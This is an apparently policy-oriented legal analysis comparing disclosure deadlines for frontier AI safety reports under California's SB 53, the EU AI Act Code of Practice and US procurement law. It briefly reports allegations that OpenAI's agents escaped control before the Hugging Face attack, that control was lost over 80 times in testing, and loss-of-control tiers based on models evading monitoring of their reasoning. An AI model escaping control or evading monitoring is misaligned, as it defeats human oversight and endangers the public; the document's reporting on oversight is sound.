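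Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the extra safeguards are needed only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

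Critics disputed both points. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

Midas has the stronger argument about timing. If a rule was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the model was ready, when nobody knew which reading would be convenient. Because OpenAI explained it in the launch document, the public learned what the rule meant only when it learned that the model had passed. OpenAI's later framework also describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have favoured adding the safeguards.

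The legal question is closer because the ambiguous wording helps OpenAI, and a court might accept its reading. Good faith would be only a limited defense. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow the framework itself.

The document was on time and fairly candid. According to Gallagher, it states on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. If the safeguards were required and missing, an earlier or fuller report would not have put them in place.

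### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: the missing risk tiers

In September 2026 Midas accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. The new allegations concerned the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in stages on 3 September. This time Midas complained mainly about missing information.

The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers of ability for most of them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for all three releases gave no tiers and had no sections for the four categories.

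OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This understates the role of the newer document, which states that it is OpenAI's framework under the California law, so OpenAI must follow it.

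OpenAI's commitments in the framework are less definite than Midas suggests. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can often address better by monitoring after release. OpenAI also describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It says it will publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but does not promise to publish the tiers. A missing tier number therefore does not by itself prove a violation.

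But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required a summary of the results by the day of deployment. Otherwise, OpenAI needs to explain why a review was inappropriate or impracticable for the most capable model it had released.

The gap matters more for loss of control than for hacking. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" for hacking under the Preparedness Framework, and a reader could guess that this corresponds to the top tier of the newer framework. But as Midas points out, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, so readers had no similar rating to guess from. Under the newer framework, a model reaches the middle tier for loss of control when it can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A reader of the card would have wanted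 to know whether OpenAI thought Astra could do that, particularly after the Hugging Face attack.

The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model behaves as intended and the limits of monitoring it. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the section to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The test results are relevant to loss of control, but readers have to work out the level of risk themselves.

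The revision also shows how easily OpenAI could have added the tiers. A developer that has done the assessment can correct an incomplete card in an afternoon, whereas building a missing safeguard may take weeks. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for a late report, an incomplete one and a failure to follow the framework. A court can consider this difference only when it judges the violation's severity.

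Midas's count also depends on the definition of deployment. Midas includes the June preview, assuming that OpenAI gave people access to that model mainly so they could use it. If the preview was primarily for evaluation, OpenAI owed no report on it, but the complaint about GPT-5.6 in July would be unaffected.

### What the attorney general has done

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February his office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. His public actions since then have concerned OpenAI's security incidents.

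In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

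Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards while training and testing models it knew to be dangerous, and missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

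OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The choice of laws makes sense because the alleged failures took place during testing, before any deployment, when SB 53 requires little beyond a periodic summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but also for injunctions, which could change how OpenAI tests its models, and for any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The suit does not resolve Midas's complaints about risk tiers and the Codex safeguards.

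### The penalty and the cost of waiting

SB 53 caps the penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion, but a company deciding whether to postpone a launch would compare the penalty with the cost of the delay.

That cost can be roughly estimated. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's revenue by 5%, and the developer would permanently lose that extra revenue for each day of delay. Suppose also that it would save nothing by waiting, and that releasing early would certainly bring one maximum penalty.

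| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of one day's delay | Delay that costs as much as the penalty | Cost of 21 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $68,000 | 15 days | $1.4 million |
| $5 billion | $685,000 | 1.5 days | $14 million |
| $20 billion | $2.7 million | 9 hours | $58 million |

The penalty is large enough to deter a company just over the revenue threshold. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a level Anthropic was approaching in early 2026 and has since passed, the penalty is less than the cost of one day's delay. The 5% revenue increase is an assumption, and if a model raised revenue by 20%, the penalty would be a quarter as large relative to the cost of delay. Some customers would buy later, which makes waiting cheaper than the table suggests, but a developer may also think the state is unlikely to sue, which lowers the expected penalty. Bad publicity and lawsuits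 under other laws could cost far more than the fine.

A developer that has finished its tests can usually publish a summary on time without delaying deployment, so even a small penalty gives it a reason to do so. The low maximum penalty matters when a test is unfinished or a safeguard doesn't work yet, because complying may then take weeks.

### Other states and outside audits

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's law, so New York's attorney general could not have used it against any of the releases Midas complained about.

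SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. It must then disclose how much those third parties were involved with each model. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

Gallagher doubts that audits would help much if companies kept writing their own rules, since an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed a framework designed to be easy to follow. She prefers the model of American financial accounting, in which an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is better because it leaves them open.

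An audit's value would also depend on its date, whoever writes the rules. An annual auditor might have examined GPT-5.3-Codex months after its release. A finding that safeguards were missing could then have supported a penalty, but it would have come too late to protect people who had already used the model. If OpenAI had needed an auditor's approval before release, the auditor would have had to decide what the ambiguous rule meant while there was still time to add the safeguards.

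## The European Union: a report due at market entry, with up to 15 business days' delay

The European Union's code of practice requires companies to give a regulator a report on a model. They must finish assessing the model before it goes on the market, but may deliver most of the report up to 15 business days afterward. Only the regulator sees the full report, which is much longer than the public summary California requires by the day of deployment.

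### The law and the code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". These are the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that took less. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

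These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The deadline for a safety report is set in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in the Commission's list of duties. The Code is voluntary, and companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final version of 10 July 2025, whose safety chapter Zacherl helped to draft.

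The drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most capable ones.

Anthropic has signed the code, according to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that Meta refused to sign in July 2025, while OpenAI hinted that it would join. A year later, OpenAI explained how its safety work aligns with the code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

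Signatories must give a Model Report, covering a model's risks and safeguards, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Meta has not signed, so the Model Report deadline does not apply to it. It must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and UGGC Avocats says the Commission has announced stricter checks for companies that do not sign.

### Whether a preview counts as market entry

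The Model Report is due when a company places the model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define this as when the model first becomes available on the EU market, for example through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a company also places a model on the market if it builds the model into a product and puts that product on the market, even if it never offers the model separately.

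This definition applies whether or not the company considers the model finished or charges users for it. A public preview in Europe is therefore market entry, and Google's "experimental" label would not have postponed a Model Report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Previews for selected partners are harder to classify. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so giving one European customer API access probably counts as market entry. Access purely for testing must not count, because the code requires outside evaluators to test most models before market entry, which would be impossible if giving them access were itself market entry. In California, the classification depends mainly on why the recipient has the model, but in the EU it also depends on where the model is available.

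Whether a Model Report was due for Claude Mythos Preview could depend on where the model was used. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to a small group of mainly American companies, and the Commission then tried for weeks without success to get access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. If none of those companies used it in the EU, Anthropic could argue that the model had not entered the EU market and that no report was due. That argument would be much weaker if a company's engineers in Dublin or Munich had access.

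So a company that keeps a dangerous model out of Europe may also withhold its report from the AI Office, although an attacker elsewhere could use the model against European targets. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The EU's definition of placing a model on the market is broader than California's in one respect. It includes purely internal use if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

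### From risk analysis to launch

A signatory must approve a safety framework at least two weeks before market entry and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. This is stricter than California's rule on framework changes, though the two-week minimum may not apply to later amendments.

The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each of the four, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no table of tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

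Next, the company tests the model. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough testing time for most risks and evaluation methods. Outside evaluators must also run tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

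The company compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, partly because tests may miss some of what the model can do. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. It gives the results and its reasons in the Model Report, and the AI Office must have access to it by the time the model enters the market.

The AI Office does not approve the launch, so the company could submit its report on the morning of the launch and go ahead without waiting for anyone to read it.

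### What may arrive late

Measure 7.7 of the code lets a signatory deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report "without delay". The interim report must contain everything listed in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, and the rest can follow.

| Part of the Model Report | What it contains | When it is due under the extension |
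|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.1 | The model's design, training, uses and versions, and how the company intends it to behave | With the full report |
| Measure 7.2 | Why the risk is acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how the company decided to proceed | In the interim report |
| Measure 7.3 | Test results and methods, at least five random samples from each relevant test, safeguards, security, and development plans for six months | With the full report |
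| Measure 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators, and why the company chose them or used none | With the full report |
| Measure 7.5 | Anything about the model that materially changes the wider risks, such as a new training technique or reasoning that humans find harder to read | In the interim report |

This is close to the middle position on timing, in which the justification must be ready before the decision but the details can follow. For a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, an interim report should have mentioned the hacking alert, because it was directly relevant to whether the risk was acceptable. The scores on individual hacking challenges could have come later.

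The AI Office can't properly check a justification without the evidence behind it. A company could state in its interim report that the model solved too few hard hacking problems to reach the next tier, without mentioning that the testers allowed only one attempt at each. The company must allow for such weaknesses in its safety margin, but it can leave the description of its test method until the full report. Signatories must keep records of their tests and key decisions and provide them on request, so the AI Office could ask for the details sooner, but it would first have to suspect that something was missing.

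Signatories must complete the full assessment before market entry, even if they use the extension for the report. The interim report must explain how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision, so a company still running its main tests on launch day could not write it honestly.

The code has no procedure for requesting the extension and no criteria for good faith, so a company might learn only after launch that the AI Office disagrees that it qualified. The code also gives no date for the interim report, but presumably it should arrive by market entry, when the full report would otherwise be due.

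Commitment 7 of the code commits signatories to creating the Model Report before market entry. On a strict reading, the complete report must exist on launch day and only its delivery may be late. The more practical reading is that the company may still be writing up tests it has finished, since a company with a complete report would hardly need another 15 business days or an interim version. A cautious company would have a full draft ready by launch anyway.

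The extension is hardest to justify for downloadable models, because the company cannot recall the weights if the AI Office finds a serious mistake in the full report. The code allows the same 15 business days for every model. A shorter extension for downloadable models, or none, would have made more sense.

### Counting the days

If a signatory places a model on the market on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report is due on Monday 22 March, 21 calendar days later. That is the fifteenth business day, counting from 2 March. The launch date also determines the latest possible dates for the earlier steps.

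| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | Last day to start 20 business days of testing |
| Monday 15 February | Last day to approve the safety framework |
| Monday 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office a framework approved on 15 February |
| Friday 26 February | Last business day to finish the assessment and judge the risk acceptable |
| Monday 1 March | Market entry, with the full or interim report due |
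| Monday 22 March | Full report due if the company uses the extension |

No sensible company would plan to start testing on 1 February, because it would have no time to analyse the results or fix a problem before launch.

The code does not define a business day, so public holidays could affect the deadline. For a launch on 15 March 2027, the full report would be due on 5 April if every weekday counts, or on 7 April if Good Friday and Easter Monday are excluded.

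By the same method, Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after launch. It opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the card on 16 April, one day after the fifteenth business day. The longer card, which included the results on dangerous abilities, took 22 business days, not counting the Easter holidays.

The code was not final until July 2025, so Google did not break it. The code's deadline also applies to a confidential report to a regulator, while Google's critics wanted a public document. Google was further from the European standard than a one-day overrun suggests, because the April card had far less detail than a Model Report and the code would have required an interim report at launch.

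### Changes after launch

A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk, and the deadline for the update depends on the cause.

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before it makes the change available. Further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer can require an update if they materially change what the model can do. When Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, it could not have relied on its existing evaluations under the code if extra computing power had materially increased the model's abilities, even if the underlying model was the same.

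If a discovery or an event prompts the update, such as a serious incident or a better test that shows the old results were wrong, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it to update the report. A fixed deadline would be hard to set because some discoveries take much longer to investigate than others. If the company no longer considers the risk acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it as necessary, without waiting until the report is updated.

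Reports of serious incidents have fixed deadlines. Signatories normally have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would seem to come under the five-day rule, but it may not count as a critical safety incident in California.

The company must send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it. If the company in the example approves an update on Friday 4 June and gives the model a new tool on Monday 7 June, the AI Office may not see the update until Friday 11 June, four days after users receive the tool. The company can also use the 15-business-day extension for an update, again with an interim report.

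The code is less clear about what a company must do when it widens access without changing the model. A material change in how people use a model can require a new assessment. A company that originally justified the risk by limiting access to 50 vetted companies would need a new justification before opening the model to everyone. However, the code requires the company to finish the update beforehand only when it makes a "deliberate change to a model", and wider access may not qualify. If the original assessment already covered general release, the company may not need an update.

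Loosening a safeguard is easier to classify. The code treats a model with different safeguards as a different version, so removing a filter probably counts as a deliberate change. California's law is less clear on this point.

Even if nothing goes wrong, a signatory must send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. Regular reports are useful because several small changes may together matter more than any one of them.

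### What the public receives

The public may receive nothing on launch day, because signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no date for doing so. A summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards in general terms, but signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken the safeguards.

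Businesses that build products on the model have better access to documentation than the public does. When the model enters the market, the company must already have documented the model's intended uses, technical requirements and training data, and must provide the parts meant for these businesses. If they need further information to understand the model's limits or to comply with the Act, the company normally has 14 days to respond. This documentation is not subject to the 15-business-day extension, but it contains much less about dangerous abilities than the Model Report does.

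A large developer that launches in California and Europe on the same day could therefore have to publish a short risk summary immediately but have three weeks to send the AI Office the full test results. The AI Office would also have the California summary, but it adds little to a proper interim report.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not fully implemented it. The Commission has said it will enforce full compliance from 2 August 2026, including through fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

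According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the 3% maximum fine is $600 million. Under the same assumptions as the Californian example, postponing a launch by 21 days would cost that company $58 million, so the maximum fine is large enough to make waiting worthwhile. The fine for a late report would probably be much smaller, if the Commission imposed one at all. The Commission would have to establish a breach of the Act, and missing a deadline under a voluntary code does not prove one.

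The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents AI companies in these matters. The safety requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The AI Office sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions late Model Reports.

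No company appears to have said publicly that it used the 15-day extension, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have announced that any did. Companies may have used it without the public knowing, because they send both the interim and the full report to the AI Office in confidence.

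## Public procurement: what a bid must contain and what may follow

A company that leaves a requested document out of its bid for a US government contract can sometimes supply it later, depending on what the document is about. The company must commit itself to the work by the bid deadline, but it can show that it is able to do the work at any time until the agency awards the contract. This rule is a useful comparison for AI developers' safety documents. It could support accepting some of them late, but it gives little support to disclosure after a release.

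### From invitation to award

In a sealed-bid purchase, an agency issues an invitation for bids that describes the work and sets the contract terms. Companies submit their prices by a deadline without seeing each other's offers. The agency then opens all the bids at once and announces the prices. It does not bargain, and it normally awards the contract to the lowest bidder after checking both the bid and the company. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

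To be responsive, a bid must offer, without qualification, to do the work on all the material terms of the invitation. The agency judges this from the bid as it stands at opening. If the bid leaves out something material, the bidder cannot add it afterwards and the agency must reject the bid, as GAO's *D.M. Wilson Lumber, Inc* (1990) explains.

The check on the company assesses its responsibility, meaning its ability to perform the contract. The agency considers factors such as finances and experience, and may use any information it receives before the award. In the Wilson case, a rival bidder had not stated how many people it employed. GAO let it supply the number after bids were opened because the number did not affect what the bidder had promised to do.

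Months can pass between bid opening and contract award. GAO's *J.E. McAmis, Inc* (2022) concerns the repair of a jetty at Coos Bay, Oregon, for which the Army received two bids.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2021 | The Army issues the invitation |
| 1 September 2021 | Bidding closes, and Trade West has offered the lower price |
| 3 September 2021 | The Army's contracting officer, who has found Trade West's experience insufficient, refers the question to the Small Business Administration |
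| 28 October 2021 | The Small Business Administration certifies that Trade West can do the job |
| 2 February 2022 | The Army tells McAmis that Trade West has won |
| 18 May 2022 | GAO dismisses McAmis's protest |

The invitation required proof that the bidder had completed a heavy marine construction project on the Pacific coast within the last 15 years. The project had to be worth more than $15 million and involve placing stones of at least 22 tons. Trade West's bid did not include this proof, and McAmis argued that the Army should have rejected it as nonresponsive. GAO disagreed because the proof concerned Trade West's ability, and the invitation had described the requirement as a standard of responsibility. The Army could therefore consider the proof at any point in the five months before the award.

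The interval also changed the result, because it gave the Small Business Administration time to overrule the contracting officer's decision against Trade West before the Army committed itself. The Administration makes the final decision on whether a small company is responsible.

### When the invitation demands the documents with the bid

The McAmis invitation made clear which test applied. Two earlier disputes were harder because the agency had told bidders to send the documents with their bids.

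GAO's *Sage Associates General Contractors, Inc* (1989) concerned a courthouse floor renovation in Mobile, Alabama, that included asbestos removal. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, told bidders to list their earlier asbestos projects, name the supervisors and workers they would use, and enclose the daily logs and air-monitoring reports from their last five asbestos jobs. Conerly Construction, the lowest bidder, did not send this information with its bid, and GSA accepted the information after the bids were opened. Sage, the next lowest bidder, protested.

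GAO ruled for the agency. Conerly had bound itself to do the work as specified when it filled in the price schedule and signed the bid, and the missing papers did not reduce that obligation. They concerned only whether Conerly could do the work. Sage pointed out that the instruction to send them with the bid was mandatory. GAO replied that an agency cannot turn a question of responsibility into one of responsiveness merely by how it words the invitation.

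GAO's *Beta Construction Company* (1996), which concerned the roof of the Social Security Administration's National Computer Center, was a closer case. GSA warned in capital letters in its invitation that it might reject bids without certain information. National Roofing, which was in line for the contract, had left out information about the makers of the roofing membrane and the insulation, the membrane maker's experience, National Roofing's own approval as an installer, and the warranty. It supplied the missing information when GSA asked. Beta argued that without this information GSA could not tell from the bid what kind of roof it would get.

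GAO ruled against Beta on every point. It stated the general rule that requirements about a bidder's capability and experience concern responsibility, while those about the product concern responsiveness. It then considered the purpose of each paper. One clause mentioned the membrane, but it required only that the manufacturer have at least five years' successful experience making it, and set no performance standard for the membrane itself. The warranty papers showed whether National could obtain a 15-year warranty, which was also a matter of ability.

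So a document can mention the product and still be about the company. An agency that wants a fact about the product to count when bids are opened has to set a requirement for the product itself.

### Why a commitment cannot wait until prices are known

Finally, Beta argued that National got "two bites at the apple", GAO's usual phrase for the advantage a bidder has when it can decide after bids are opened whether its own bid will be valid.

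Suppose a company bids $900,000 to replace a roof but leaves unclear whether the price includes removing the old one. When the bids are opened, the company learns that its rivals bid $1.1 million and $1.15 million. The $200,000 gap is a sign that it overlooked a cost. If it may clarify its bid now, it can say that removal is extra, let the agency reject the bid, and escape a contract that would probably lose money. If the rivals had bid $910,000 and $920,000, it could have confirmed that removal was included and taken the work. The rivals have no such choice because their bids were complete. The agency suffers too, because companies that can back out have less reason to price carefully.

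GAO found that National had no such choice, because its bid was a complete commitment and nothing National did later could make it nonresponsive. This answer is sound but somewhat formal, since National could have regretted its price, refused to send the papers and waited for GSA to find it incapable. GAO acknowledged that this is possible whenever a company's responsibility is in question. But withholding the papers is a less reliable way out than a defective bid, because an agency may judge responsibility on any information it has and might award the contract anyway.

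### What the agency may refuse to do

A bidder with missing documents has no right to a reminder. GAO's *Chags Health Information Technology, LLC* (2019) shows the limits most clearly. It concerned a negotiated purchase, in which companies submit proposals and the agency weighs quality as well as price and may hold discussions with them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was choosing companies to compete for up to $20 billion of information technology work, and 552 had submitted proposals by the deadline of 16 May 2016. One of them, Chags, included a partner's financial statement as an encrypted file. The partner said it had emailed the password to NIH five days before the deadline, but NIH could find no such message. More than a year later, the contracting officer asked for the password. The partner sent it within two days, and NIH confirmed receipt. The next month, NIH rejected the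 proposal because it had not received the password by the deadline.

GAO upheld the protest. The statement concerned the team's finances and therefore its responsibility. NIH had no duty to ask for the password and could have rejected the proposal if it had never received it. But GAO ruled that once the contracting officer had the password, he could not ignore it. In an earlier dispute over the same purchase, GAO had let NIH reject AttainX, a company that had not supplied an accountant's document by the time NIH evaluated its proposal.

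An article on the legal news site JD Supra concludes that an agency cannot reject responsibility documents as late if it has them before the award, or before any earlier round of elimination. This is sensible advice for contractors, but it goes slightly further than the decision. GAO said it was not setting a hard rule, and that an agency need not delay an award indefinitely while a company gathers its documents. It also found this case unusually easy because NIH already had the statement itself before the deadline, so nobody could have altered its contents.

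In negotiated purchases, a proposal must also be technically acceptable, meaning that it meets the agency's requirements for the work or product. All competitors must satisfy this test by the same deadline. If Chags had left out part of its technical proposal, it could not have relied on the rule that applied to its financial statement.

### The European Union: declare first, prove before the award

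In EU public procurement, bidders normally provide full proof of their eligibility after they bid. Under Article 59 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public contracts, a bidder first submits a standard form called the European Single Procurement Document. In it, the bidder declares that no ground for exclusion, such as a conviction for fraud or corruption, applies and that it meets the buyer's conditions on finances and technical ability. The buyer must accept this declaration as preliminary evidence in place of certificates.

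Before awarding the contract, the buyer must normally require the intended winner to submit up-to-date certificates. It can skip this if it already has them or can get them free from a national database. It may also ask any bidder for documents earlier if it needs them to run the procedure properly.

The procedure greatly reduces paperwork. If 20 companies bid and each would need six certificates, the buyer receives six instead of 120. But the buyer may discover only at the end that its preferred bidder does not qualify, and then has to turn to another. The law discourages false declarations by allowing buyers to exclude a company for serious misrepresentation.

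The declaration covers only the company's qualifications, so the bidder must still describe what it is offering. European buyers, like American ones, therefore allow more time for proof about the company than for the offer.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Suppose an agency wants to buy an AI model and several developers compete. A developer's financial accounts, the experience of its staff and its protection against theft all bear on its ability to perform, so they resemble matters of responsibility and the developer could submit them after the bid. The model's abilities and safeguards are facts about the product, which the Beta decision ties to responsiveness, so on this reading the capability findings are due by the bid deadline.

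This claims too much, because responsiveness depends on what a bidder promises, not on whether it has shown that it can keep the promise. Conerly's signature was enough in Mobile. A developer could likewise submit a responsive bid by promising that its model would refuse to help with biological weapons, without enclosing any test results. A roofing contractor can promise to meet a requirement with some confidence because it can choose materials with known properties. A developer often can't tell whether its model meets a requirement until it has tested the model, so its promise is much less reliable without the results.

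| What the developer supplies | Closest procurement test | Latest time to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, staff experience, security audits | Responsibility | Before the award |
| A promise that the model meets the buyer's requirements | Responsiveness | With the bid |
| Test results, if the buyer evaluates them as part of the offer | Technical acceptability, in a negotiated purchase | The common deadline for proposals |

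The procurement rules also do not rank documents by their importance for safety. Conerly could send some papers late, including air-monitoring reports from asbestos jobs, which were more informative about the danger to people than anything else in the case. An unclear price can get a bid rejected even though it endangers nobody. The strict deadline exists mainly to keep the competition fair, and a developer deciding whether to release a model is not in that kind of competition.

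The bigger problem with using these rules to defend late disclosure is that in every dispute in which GAO allowed late information, the agency still had to receive it before awarding the contract. Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after launch. The equivalent would be a roofer proving its qualifications three weeks after starting work. The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires at least an interim report on a model's risks around market entry but allows much of the evidence to follow later, which is more lenient than either the GAO decisions or Article 59.

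A model release also has no separate buyer who can refuse it. The developer judges its own work, whereas in procurement an agency decides whether a bidder is responsible. Rival bidders can also protest to GAO, and they have a reason to look for defects because they may win the contract if the protest succeeds. The Midas Project had no comparable right when it complained about OpenAI's releases in California, where only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

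The argument about "two bites at the apple" applies much better here. OpenAI already knew GPT-5.3-Codex's test results when it clarified its rule on extra safeguards at the model's release. Like a bidder that completes its commitment after seeing rivals' prices, it had useful information before it settled what it was committing to.

### What US agencies must request when they buy AI

Federal agencies now have to ask for some model documents in every purchase of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for agencies. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from the vendor in their solicitations:

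- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the government's principles.

Under those principles, which come from a July 2025 executive order, models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, so the documents should come before the award, although the memo sets no deadline for vendors to supply them.

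Agencies may ask for more, including the results and methods of bias tests, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought wants such requests to stay close to the two principles and, where practicable, to avoid sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo does not require results on dangerous abilities. It notes that cards often include identified risks and benchmark scores but sets no minimum for them. Google's April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which omitted the hacking alert, would probably have met the memo's requirements.

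An agency can require more of the card by making it part of the evaluation. The memo allows this if the agency states it in the solicitation, and advises agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. In a sealed-bid purchase, the Sage decision would limit the effect of describing them that way. But buyers of AI systems will usually want to compare quality as well as price, and in a negotiated purchase they can make the card count towards technical acceptability.

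Some agencies may get the documents late or not at all. Many buy models through resellers, which depend on the developer's willingness to share information. Vought asks agencies to add the requirements to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Staff may therefore have been using a model for some time before anyone requests its card. The memo does not apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there as far as practicable. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

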